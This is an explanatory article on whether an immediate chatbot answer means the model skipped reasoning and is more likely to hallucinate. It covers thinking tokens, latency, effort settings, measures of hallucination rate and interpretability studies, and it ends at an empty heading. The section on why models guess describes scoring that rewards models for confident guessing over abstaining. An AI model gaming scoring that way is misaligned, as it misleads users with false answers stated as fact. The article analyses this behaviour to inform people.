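# Do immediate answers to complex questions mean that a language model skipped reasoning and is more likely to hallucinate?

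## The claim and the terms it depends on

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reply immediately or generate working text first. Providers call this text thinking or reasoning, and they often hide it from the user. Because it takes time to generate, many people believe that a chatbot that answers a hard question immediately has only predicted plausible words, and that its answer is more likely to be false.

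Suppose a user asks where the doctoral adviser of a little-known chemist went to university. Answering requires two facts, who the adviser was and where that person studied. The reply starts within a second and names a university. Should its speed make the user trust it less?

People judge answers by how they arrive. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, gave 240 participants a chat assistant whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay was artificial and the same model wrote every reply, yet people who waited 2 seconds rated the output less thoughtful than people who waited longer, and participants often took the pause for deliberation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The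 site showed some answers word by word as the model wrote them, and others all at once from storage. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared word by word and 29% when it appeared all at once, and voters more often called it incorrect in the second case. Among answers shown word by word, though, a longer wait had no detectable benefit, so voters seem to have penalized text that appears all at once and not short waits in general. Both studies measured what people think of fast answers, not whether fast answers are false more often.

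### Tokens, passes and thinking

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the string DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of eight letters. To produce each new token, the network runs the text so far through its layers, which is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so when a model answers immediately, the computation behind the first token of its answer is only one pass deep. If the model writes working text first, each token of that text takes another pass, and later passes can use the tokens that earlier ones produced.

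Thinking tokens are the tokens of the working text a model generates before its answer. OpenAI calls them reasoning tokens. It hides their content from developers but bills for them and reports how many a reply used, which can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An immediate answer is one with no thinking tokens before it, regardless of how long it took to appear on the screen.

Many models can run with thinking on or off. With thinking off, a model produces no thinking tokens, although it can still write out steps in the visible reply. Even with thinking on, a model may answer a simple factual question directly, without thinking, according to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Some of the newest models can't run with thinking off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning to "none", and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude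 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models that do not support disabled thinking, while Claude Opus 4.8 still does. An experiment that compares the two modes needs a model that offers both, so it can't use some of the newest models.

Some controls set thinking at levels between off and unlimited. A thinking budget is a number of thinking tokens that caps or guides how much the model thinks, and an effort level is a looser setting such as "low" or "high". With some openly released models, researchers also force longer thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) uses this method alongside budgets and effort levels. The realised thinking, which is the amount a model actually does, can be much less than its setting allows.

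### The four steps of the claim

The usual explanation for the warning starts from how models generate text. The University of Florida's *Why Does AI Hallucinate?*, a library guide, is typical: models predict the most likely next word, and they do not look up an obscure fact. As a description of a model working without a search tool, this is fair. But it fits slow answers as well as fast ones, since a model produces its thinking tokens by predicting the next token too. So prediction by itself cannot be what makes the fast answer worse. To get from a short wait to a false answer, the claim needs a longer argument:

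1. A short wait means that the model generated few thinking tokens or none.
2. A model that generated no thinking tokens did no reasoning.
3. A model that does no reasoning makes more errors on complex questions.
4. Those errors are hallucinations, and not abstentions (replies such as "I don't know") or slips in the working.

Any of these could fail while the others hold, and no single experiment tests them all.

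Testing whether waiting time tracks the number of thinking tokens requires records of both for the same replies. Other things also affect waiting time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the replayed answers filled the screen in a fraction of a second, but a model had generated them earlier, so the replay speed was unrelated to how much thinking, if any, the model had used.

Whether a model without thinking tokens has reasoned depends partly on what "reasoning" means. If it means written working, the model has skipped it by definition, but we can't infer anything about the quality of the answer from that. If it means combining facts or computing intermediate results, some of it might happen inside a forward pass. Evidence for that has to come from questions that a model must answer without writing any steps down, or from measurements inside the network. People also dispute whether written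 working shows real reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how Apple researchers dismissed such text as an "Illusion of Thinking", and how models that write it went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The right way to test the link between reasoning and errors is to run the same model on the same questions with thinking on and with thinking off. Comparing two different models gives weaker evidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten trials, it returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. This illustrates how working text can help a model that processes text as tokens rather than letters. But V3 and R1 differ in their training, and concluding that R1 is the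 better model for the task requires assuming that their training data were similar.

To tell whether a model's errors are hallucinations, a test has to grade abstentions separately from wrong answers. Suppose switching thinking off lowers a model's share of correct answers from 50% to 40%. If the lost ten points all became "I don't know", the user gets less help but no additional false answers. If they became confident wrong answers, the claim is right about what matters most to the user. A test that reports only accuracy would show the same drop in both cases.

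### Would thinking have helped, or is speed a warning sign?

"Fast answers are more likely to be wrong" has two meanings, and people confuse them. The causal meaning is that a given fast answer would have been better if the model had thought first. The evidential meaning is that, among the answers users receive, fast ones are wrong more often than slow ones.

The causal reading can be true even when fast answers are wrong less often than slow ones, because models do not use thinking on a random selection of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. It answers the easy ones immediately and gets 76 right, but would have got 78 right with thinking. It thinks about the hard ones and gets 12 right, but would have got 6 right without thinking. Thinking helps with both kinds of question, so the causal reading is true. Yet 5% of the fast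 answers are wrong, compared with 40% of the slow ones, so a user would be mistaken to trust the fast answers less.

A small model may reply quickly and often be wrong because it never learned the facts. Its speed is then a warning sign, even if no amount of reasoning would correct its answers.

The folk advice rests on an evidential claim, that users can judge an answer partly by how long it took. The reason people give for the advice is a causal claim about how thinking affects an answer. Evidence for the causal claim is not by itself evidence for the advice. The user who asked about the chemist has one answer and a sense of how long it took, and needs to know whether the evidential claim is true to decide whether to trust that answer. The causal claim matters if the chatbot also offers a button that makes it think for longer.

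### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat them as a special case of error. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, defines them slightly more broadly as fluent content without factual support. This definition also covers unsupported statements that happen to be true. Together, the two definitions make a hallucination a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The chatbot hallucinates if it names a university that the chemist's adviser never attended, and abstains if it replies that it does not know.

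A reasoning error is a mistake in the steps leading to an answer. For example, a model might have the adviser's birth year and graduation year right but subtract one from the other incorrectly. Reasoning errors can overlap with hallucinations, because a wrong result stated without qualification is also a falsehood presented as fact. Researchers also draw the line between them differently. Kalai and colleagues classify the letter-counting mistake as an "intrinsic" hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the prompt, and reserve "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or the outside world.

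Whether answering quickly makes a mistake more likely depends on what would have prevented the mistake. A model can count the letters in DEEPSEEK by working carefully, because the question contains them. But careful working can't produce a stranger's birthday if the date isn't in the question and the model never learned it. So evidence that thinking improves answers to arithmetic or logic puzzles doesn't show that it prevents false factual claims.

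Contradicting a supplied document is another kind of failure. When a user pastes in a contract and the summary gets the notice period wrong, the model had the correct information but used it incorrectly. The question about the chemist is closed-book, because the model has no document or search tool and has to rely on what it learned in training. A low rate of mistakes in summaries is therefore only weak evidence that the model will answer this question correctly.

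### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why a model that lacks a fact often gives a specific answer instead of abstaining. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern. On their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach it to abstain in such cases, but developers judge models by tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on these tests guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for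 abstaining.

Their remedy is a penalty. Tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing at birthdays stops paying.

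Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing is the best policy whether or not a model thinks before it answers, and the analysis explicitly covers reasoning models. It does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Scored on accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, despite giving nearly three times as many false answers. Both are reasoning models, so the presence or absence of thinking cannot explain the gap.

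### Three denominators for one "hallucination rate"

The term "hallucination rate" is ambiguous when a model declines to answer some questions. A published rate might divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions asked, the number the model attempted, or the number it failed to answer correctly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives figures for trying all of these. They come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model is told to answer only if it is confident. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly, abstained on 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong. The table compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model from the same company. The last two rows and the share that Mythos 5 answered correctly are calculated from the published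 figures.

| AA-Omniscience, closed-book | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Abstained | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 49.9% | 78.6% |

So the same set of answers gives Sonnet 5 a hallucination rate of about 27%, 36% or 50%, depending on the definition. The choice of definition can even reverse a ranking. Mythos 5 gives fewer false answers than Sonnet 5 and is wrong less often when it answers, but its rate in the last row is far higher. This is because it answers more questions correctly and rarely abstains on the few that remain.

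The wrong share is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions. An operator can use it to estimate how many wrong answers a thousand questions will bring. Anthropic calls it the most direct measure of factual hallucination, and Zhao and colleagues report it as the "hallucination ratio". The error rate when answering divides wrong answers by questions attempted. It suits the user with the question about the chemist, who already has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be false. Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly, including those with partly correct answers. This rate measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

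The choice of measure matters for any test of thinking, because thinking may change how often a model answers as well as how often it is right. In an invented example, a model with thinking off gets 20 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60. With thinking on, it gets 45 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its wrong share rises from 20% to 30%, but its error rate when answering falls from 50% to 40%. Two researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether thinking causes or prevents hallucinations, depending on which measure they used.

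## What a short wait reveals about how much a model thought

The claim starts from the clock: the reply came quickly, so the model must have generated few thinking tokens or none. In the simplest case, where a chatbot shows nothing until the model has finished thinking, the wait for the first word has four parts:

wait = queueing + reading the prompt + (thinking tokens ÷ generation speed) + first words of the answer

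A request first waits in a queue at the provider until a chip starts on it. The model then reads the prompt by running the user's text, the earlier conversation and any attached documents through its layers. Finally, it generates its thinking tokens one after another, followed by the first words of the answer. Thinking affects only this last step, where generation speed matters as much as the number of tokens. For example, 800 thinking tokens take 10 seconds at 80 tokens a second but 0.4 seconds at 2,000 tokens a second, which few people would notice as a pause.

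The length of the wait limits how much a model could have thought before replying. If a reply starts after two seconds and the model generates 80 tokens a second, it can't have produced more than 160 thinking tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second the limit is 4,000, enough for several pages of working. So users can rule out long thinking from a short wait only if they know the model's speed, and they usually don't.

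### The same thinking at different speeds

The speed of one model on one chip varies a good deal with the number of people using it. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) timed a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on an Nvidia B300, a current data-center chip. A new token appeared every 2.15 milliseconds for a single user, but every 6.35 milliseconds for each of sixteen users sharing the chip. At those rates, 800 thinking tokens take 1.7 seconds for the single user and 5.1 seconds for each of the sixteen.

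Faster chips could shrink the pause much further. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip built around a single model design, with the model's weights stored next to the circuits that use them. They estimate that it would generate nearly 20,000 tokens a second for each of twelve users. When they replayed an AI agent's reasoning turns, an average turn took 2.46 seconds at the B300's speed and 57 milliseconds at the estimated speed of the new chip. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet, and the estimates come from the company developing it. Still, the replayed reasoning is the same in both cases, and only the wait on the B300 is long enough to notice.

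Drafting, also known as speculative decoding, is another way to speed up generation. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass. When the large model accepts the proposals, it produces several tokens in the time it would take to produce one. The large model still processes every token in the final text, so drafting makes the thinking faster without removing any of it. In simulations, Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that their drafting model sped up large open models by up to 6.6 times at the highest reasoning effort. That speedup would cut the 10-second pause in the example above to about 1.5 seconds.

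When many requests open with the same long instructions, a provider can cache the result of reading them and reuse it, which Anthropic says reduces both cost and response time. This shortens the reading, but the model still generates new thinking tokens for each question. Returning a stored answer, as the French comparison site did, requires no new thinking.

Response time also depends on the length of the prompt. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, asked models to find quotations in a US Congress transcript of about 120,000 tokens and return the time each was spoken. When a conventional search program first cut the transcript down to a short passage, the average response time fell from about 16 seconds to 8. The models had less to read, but they also used fewer thinking tokens, and the response time alone doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

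All of this depends on the answer starting after the thinking ends, and in some products it no longer does. OpenAI describes models that can produce visible text before and between stretches of thinking. It advises developers who want the first word sooner to ask for a short preamble, after which the model reasons in more depth. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT response may begin while the model is still thinking, with more detail to follow. For such replies, the time to the first word doesn't even set an upper limit on how much thinking went into the rest.

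### What determines how much a model thinks

Products settle the amount of thinking in several ways, and what a fast reply means depends on which one is in use.

The simplest is a mode that the user picks. ChatGPT's paid plans offer levels from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, though not every plan includes all of them. People on the free plan get a fast default and can select Think for harder questions. In October 2026 OpenAI stated that on its Plus and Pro plans, Instant does not switch to a higher level when a request is complex or when the user asks ChatGPT to "think harder". It can still switch for safety reasons. If a Plus subscriber asks a hard question in Instant, a quick reply therefore mostly shows which mode is selected. The model may still have done some reasoning, because OpenAI describes Instant as fast, which doesn't mean it uses no thinking tokens. The newest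 version of Instant runs on GPT-6.2, and developers who use the GPT-6.2 models directly cannot turn their reasoning off.

A router takes the choice away from the user by sending each question to whichever model seems to suit it, typically a fast one or a slower one that thinks. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.1 Auto routed each query to the best-suited model, while GPT-5.1 Instant could decide by itself when to think. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described a "single auto-switching system" in 2026, before the present levels replaced it for most individual subscribers. Business customers still have a setting that lets Instant add thinking automatically.

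Usage limits can also change which model answers. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. If replies get faster after that, it is because the model changed, not because of the questions.

Developers who build on these models choose an effort level instead. OpenAI's levels range from "none" to "max", but few models support all of them. For example, the lowest level OpenAI lists for GPT-6.1 Sol is "low". Google's levels for its Gemini 3 models range from "minimal" to "high". Google warns that "minimal" does not guarantee that thinking is off, since the model may still reason a little on complex tasks, and that at "high" the first word of the answer may take significantly longer to arrive.

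Effort levels leave much of the decision about thinking to the model. With what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, Claude assesses how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer, so one conversation can contain replies with and without thinking. At the default level, "high", Claude almost always thinks. At "medium" it may skip thinking for simple queries, and at "low" it keeps thinking to a minimum. Anthropic says adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, but the amount of thinking can still vary. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message also encourages Claude to think on that turn, whereas a similar request in ChatGPT's Instant mode does not change the thinking level.

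When a model sets its own amount of reasoning, a short wait suggests that it treated the question as easy. When a router chooses which model responds, a short wait may mean that a smaller model wrote the answer. When the reasoning mode is fixed, users can infer little about the question from the wait. Whether speed is a usable warning of error depends on how good these choices are, which users can't judge from the length of the wait.

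### Requested and realised thinking

Even someone who knows the setting may not know how much the model thought. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, ran into this problem while testing whether longer thinking makes models less prone to human decision biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. The test used 30 short management scenarios and requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Kraishan also recorded how many thinking tokens each reply used. The averages were these:

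| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within every ceiling and far below the larger ones. Raising its ceiling eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, increased its thinking by about 40%. GPT-5.1 did the same small amount of thinking at every ceiling above zero, partly because Kraishan sent all requests through a gateway, OpenRouter. GPT-5.1 accepts only effort levels, so OpenRouter had to convert each ceiling into a level. A developer who set the levels directly might see more variation. The ceilings did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. At the 1,024 setting, 79% of R1's replies and 52% of Qwen3's went over the limit, and both models averaged more than a thousand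 thinking tokens when asked for none.

McCammon found a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash on the transcript task. He tested budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 thinking tokens, plus a "dynamic" setting in which the model determines the amount, running each 180 times on both the best and the worst of several prompt layouts. Average thinking ranged only from 589 to 849 tokens. With the worst layout, the model used an average of 710 tokens on a budget of 5,000 and 751 on a budget of 20,000. Turning thinking on raised accuracy with that layout from 37% to between 71% and 77%, but there was no steady trend among the budgets above zero, as one would expect if the model did about the same amount of thinking each time.

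Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes thinking levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees, and Google notes that a model may use more or fewer tokens than its thinking budget. Anthropic likewise says that its effort setting does not guarantee a token count. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a hard cap, but it covers thinking and the answer together. An OpenAI request that reaches the cap too early can return no answer, although the developer still pays for the thinking.

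The task often affects how much a model reasons more than the thinking setting does. Picking an option in a management scenario or locating a quotation takes limited reasoning, far less than hard mathematics. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the open model Qwen3-8B with thinking on. Its outputs averaged 4,384 tokens on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and 11,395 tokens, 2.6 times as many, on AIME24, a set of harder problems from an American competition.

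An experiment that raises a model's thinking budget can't show whether extra thinking helps unless the model uses the extra tokens. GPT-5.1 did no extra thinking when Kraishan raised its ceiling from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so a lack of improvement in its answers would not be evidence against extra thinking. Kraishan avoided this problem by comparing bias with the number of tokens each model used, and still found no reliable decline in bias as thinking increased. Comparing no thinking with some thinking is safer, provided the model obeys the request for none, as Claude and GPT-5.1 did but the other two models did not.

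### Reasoning that moves into the visible answer

With thinking off, a model can still write out steps in its visible answer, and some models do so often.

Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. On the AIME24 problems, Qwen3's answers averaged 4,062 tokens and the older model's 1,729. Only Qwen3's answers contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which mark a change of course. In one geometry problem, Qwen3 left its thinking section empty, worked through numbered steps in the answer, stopped to correct itself, and reached the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it reached the correct answer, 113.

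They then used another language model to judge whether the answers contained reasoning. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three sets of questions, it found written reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers produced with thinking off. However, the questions were mathematics and science problems, and the prompt in the geometry example included an explicit instruction to reason step by step. Turning thinking off therefore doesn't prevent written reasoning, but these results don't measure how often it appears in a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions.

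Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a separate study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent, covered a wider range of models. They gave 25 model configurations the same 2,415 questions about images, once with thinking on and once with it off. A judge model looked for leaked reasoning in the visible answer, such as draft analysis, self-correction or narration of the process. Short, polished explanations didn't count. Every configuration leaked more often with thinking off, but the rates differed enormously:

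| Answers with leaked reasoning | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.39% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.35% | 1.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.93% | 1.93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29% | 0.00% |

Wang and colleagues built the test from questions likely to provoke such failures and paid particular attention to difficult answers given with thinking off, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute numbers. With thinking off, Kimi-K2.6 leaked reasoning in nearly half its answers, while GPT-5.5 leaked almost none.

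Training is one reason reasoning moves into the answer. In the same study, the researchers trained two small Qwen models with thinking off, rewarding them only for correct answers. Accuracy rose slightly, but the share of answers with leaked reasoning also rose, from 26% to 34% in the smaller model and from 23% to 32% in the larger. If written steps help a model reach the right answer, rewarding right answers will encourage it to write those steps wherever it can, including in the answer. When the researchers added a small penalty for leaked reasoning and related faults, leakage fell below its starting level in both models, and average accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the version trained without the penalty. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes the problem to the network's design instead. It gives the two modes separate pathways inside the model and reports far less leakage and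 higher accuracy with thinking off.

When a model reasons visibly, its first word can appear immediately while its conclusion comes hundreds of tokens later. The folk advice doesn't distinguish between these two moments. A model that starts typing at once and works through the problem on screen has answered "immediately" in the sense defined earlier, since no thinking tokens came first. But its conclusion is still based on written steps, unlike that of a model that immediately opens with its conclusion.

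### What a user or developer can check

The mode or thinking level that a chatbot displays is better evidence of how much the model thought than the length of the pause. It isn't conclusive, because a usage limit may switch the user to another model and some modes don't fix the amount of thinking. The thinking text on screen is weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, the text shown for Claude is always a summary, and developers can leave it out, so an empty display doesn't mean that the model did no thinking.

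Developers can measure thinking directly, because the usage record sent with each reply includes the number of thinking tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic put the number in the details of the output-token count, and Google reports it in a field called thoughtsTokenCount. In a sample record from Anthropic, 312 of a reply's 348 output tokens were thinking, leaving about 36 for everything the user saw. The count would be the same whether the model generated those 312 tokens at 80 a second, which would take 3.9 seconds, or at 2,000 a second, which would take less than a fifth of a second.

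If the count is zero, only the answer itself is left to check. When the reply about the chemist opens with the name of a university, the model wrote no intermediate steps before giving its conclusion. If the reply first names the adviser and then says where that person studied, the model had already written one of the two facts before it reached its conclusion.

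## Whether a model that answers at once has reasoned

A language model produces thinking tokens by prediction, just as it produces an answer. On the folk view, though, a model that names the chemist's university without any thinking tokens has done only "shallow token prediction" and no reasoning. The two modes differ in how much computation comes before the answer. A model that answers immediately uses a single forward pass, and one that thinks first often uses hundreds more.

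A forward pass is shallow in the computer science sense, because it takes a fixed number of stages however long the input is. People who call a chatbot's answer shallow usually mean that the model matched surface patterns in the question and worked nothing out. Researchers have tested that idea by looking inside models and by giving them problems to solve without letting them write out any steps.

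### What a fixed number of layers can do

A language model processes all the tokens of a question in parallel, one layer at a time. Each layer moves information between the tokens' positions and processes the information at each position. Later layers can use what earlier layers computed, so the model can take several steps without writing any of them down. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take, and a longer question adds positions to process in parallel without adding layers. Qwen3-32B, an open model, has 64 layers whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand.

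This becomes a problem when every step depends on the one before. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges the whole row. The natural way to find where each cup ends up is to go through the list in order and keep track, because each instruction applies to the arrangement that the previous one left.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that no model with a fixed number of layers can immediately answer the mathematical version of this puzzle for lists of every length, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Such a model can solve it for any length if it writes down the current arrangement after each instruction, because the next pass reads that arrangement as input and can use all its layers for the next instruction.

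They also trained small models on the puzzle. Models that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, even though their training data included the correct partial results. Models that wrote out the partial results learned the task with only a few layers.

Some problems need many more written steps than others. For example, a model that answers immediately also can't decide whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets, if the map can be arbitrarily large. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a few written steps barely help, again assuming standard conjectures. The model still can't solve the map problem if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that an input a thousand times longer adds about ten steps. A slightly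 idealized model can solve puzzles like the one with the cups using about one step per input token, and it can solve the map problem if the number of steps is proportional to the square of the input's length.

These proofs concern inputs that can grow without limit, so they don't settle whether a given model can answer a given question. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far small models get in practice. The researchers trained models to track the arrangement in a close relative of the cups puzzle, which has 60 possible arrangements, without writing anything. A model with 2 layers stayed correct for about 8 steps, one with 4 layers for about 30, and one with 8 layers for about 110. A model can manage more steps than it has layers because it can merge instructions in parallel, combining the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth. Models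 that wrote down the result of each step solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 steps.

The question about the chemist takes two steps, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for that. The theory therefore supports the folk view only for problems that take many steps, each depending on the one before, such as a long calculation or a puzzle with many moves.

A model with enough layers may still not have learned to use them, though. He and colleagues put their puzzle into words and gave it to Qwen3 models of several sizes. With only four rearrangements to follow, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time when it could think first. Without thinking first, no model scored above 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The models did equally badly on two easier versions that a single pass can in principle solve at any length. So they lacked the skill to do this puzzle in one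 pass, and the depth limit can't be the whole explanation.

### Evidence of steps inside the network

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it combines facts within a pass. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts such as "Texas" or "capital". For a given prompt, they mapped which features activated which others, then checked the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as predicted.

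The researchers gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorized the end of the sentence, the swap should have made no difference. The researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can come partly from reasoning and partly from association.

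The question about the chemist has the same structure, with the adviser in place of Texas. But many texts mention that Dallas is in Texas, and few mention who supervised a little-known chemist. The Dallas experiment shows that a model can link two facts without writing either down, but not that it has the facts it needs about the chemist.

The same methods revealed intermediate results in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated along one path that the sum was near 92, and along another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Combining these results gave 95. When the model completed (4 + 5) × 3, features for the sum 9 fed into the multiplication, and it answered 27 without writing the 9.

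The researchers also found that a model that produces one word at a time can still plan further ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They then inserted a planned word of their own choice in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of that account, one of the researchers notes that to begin the reply "An astronomer" with "An" and not "A", a model must already have settled on the next word.

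A model can even choose between answering and abstaining without written reasoning. Anthropic describes a circuit in Claude that is on by default and leads it to say that it lacks the information. When Claude recognizes a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features switch that circuit off. For an invented person, Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and Claude declines to answer. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the circuit can switch off anyway, and Claude then makes up an answer. This could lead to a false answer about the chemist if the name is only vaguely familiar to the model.

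Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. Their work therefore shows that a model can reason within a pass, but not how often it does so when a user asks a hard question.

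### How far ahead the internal states reach

Choosing a rhyme in advance is easier than knowing the result of a calculation before doing it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model already has its final answer when it has just begun to think. If it does, the thinking that follows may add little.

The researchers ran Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model, which they had trained on the same tasks, on 12 sets of questions. They recorded each model's internal activity throughout the thinking text and trained a small add-on network, called a probe, to predict the final answer from that activity. They trained other probes to predict the next few tokens and the total length of the thinking.

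One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a string. The accuracy of the probe for the final answer stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted almost the whole string, then rose above 90%. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe did much better than chance from the first few tokens. On almost every task, though, this early signal was less accurate than the answer Qwen3-32B gave with thinking off. Xu and colleagues interpret the signal as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan the model had already worked through. The probes for upcoming text also lost accuracy quickly beyond the next couple of tokens, except on highly repetitive tasks such as counting.

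The model's immediate answers followed the same pattern. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B scored 47% on the odd-or-even task and 45% on a task about finding a path through a network, where guessing would give 50%. On the commonsense questions it scored 78%, where guessing would give 20%.

Xu and colleagues then used the early signal to decide when thinking was unnecessary. If the probe's confidence was high within the first five thinking tokens, they stopped the thinking and took an immediate answer. With Qwen3-32B, they did this on 16% of the commonsense questions and 12% of the general-knowledge questions, but on none of the counting problems. Average accuracy across all 12 sets fell by only 0.03 percentage points. So for some questions, an immediate answer is as good as one given after thinking, and the model's internal state helps to identify those questions.

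The study is limited evidence about immediate answers because it covered only Qwen models, used only questions with a short list of possible answers, and probed the models while they were thinking. A probe can also miss information because of how the network encodes it. This is less of a concern on the counting task, because the same probe easily detected the answer once the counting was nearly done.

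The short horizon is compatible with Claude planning its rhymes. A model can choose "rabbit" once it has read the first line because that choice depends only on words already in the text, whereas whether a count is odd or even depends on work the model hasn't done yet.

### Competition problems with no working

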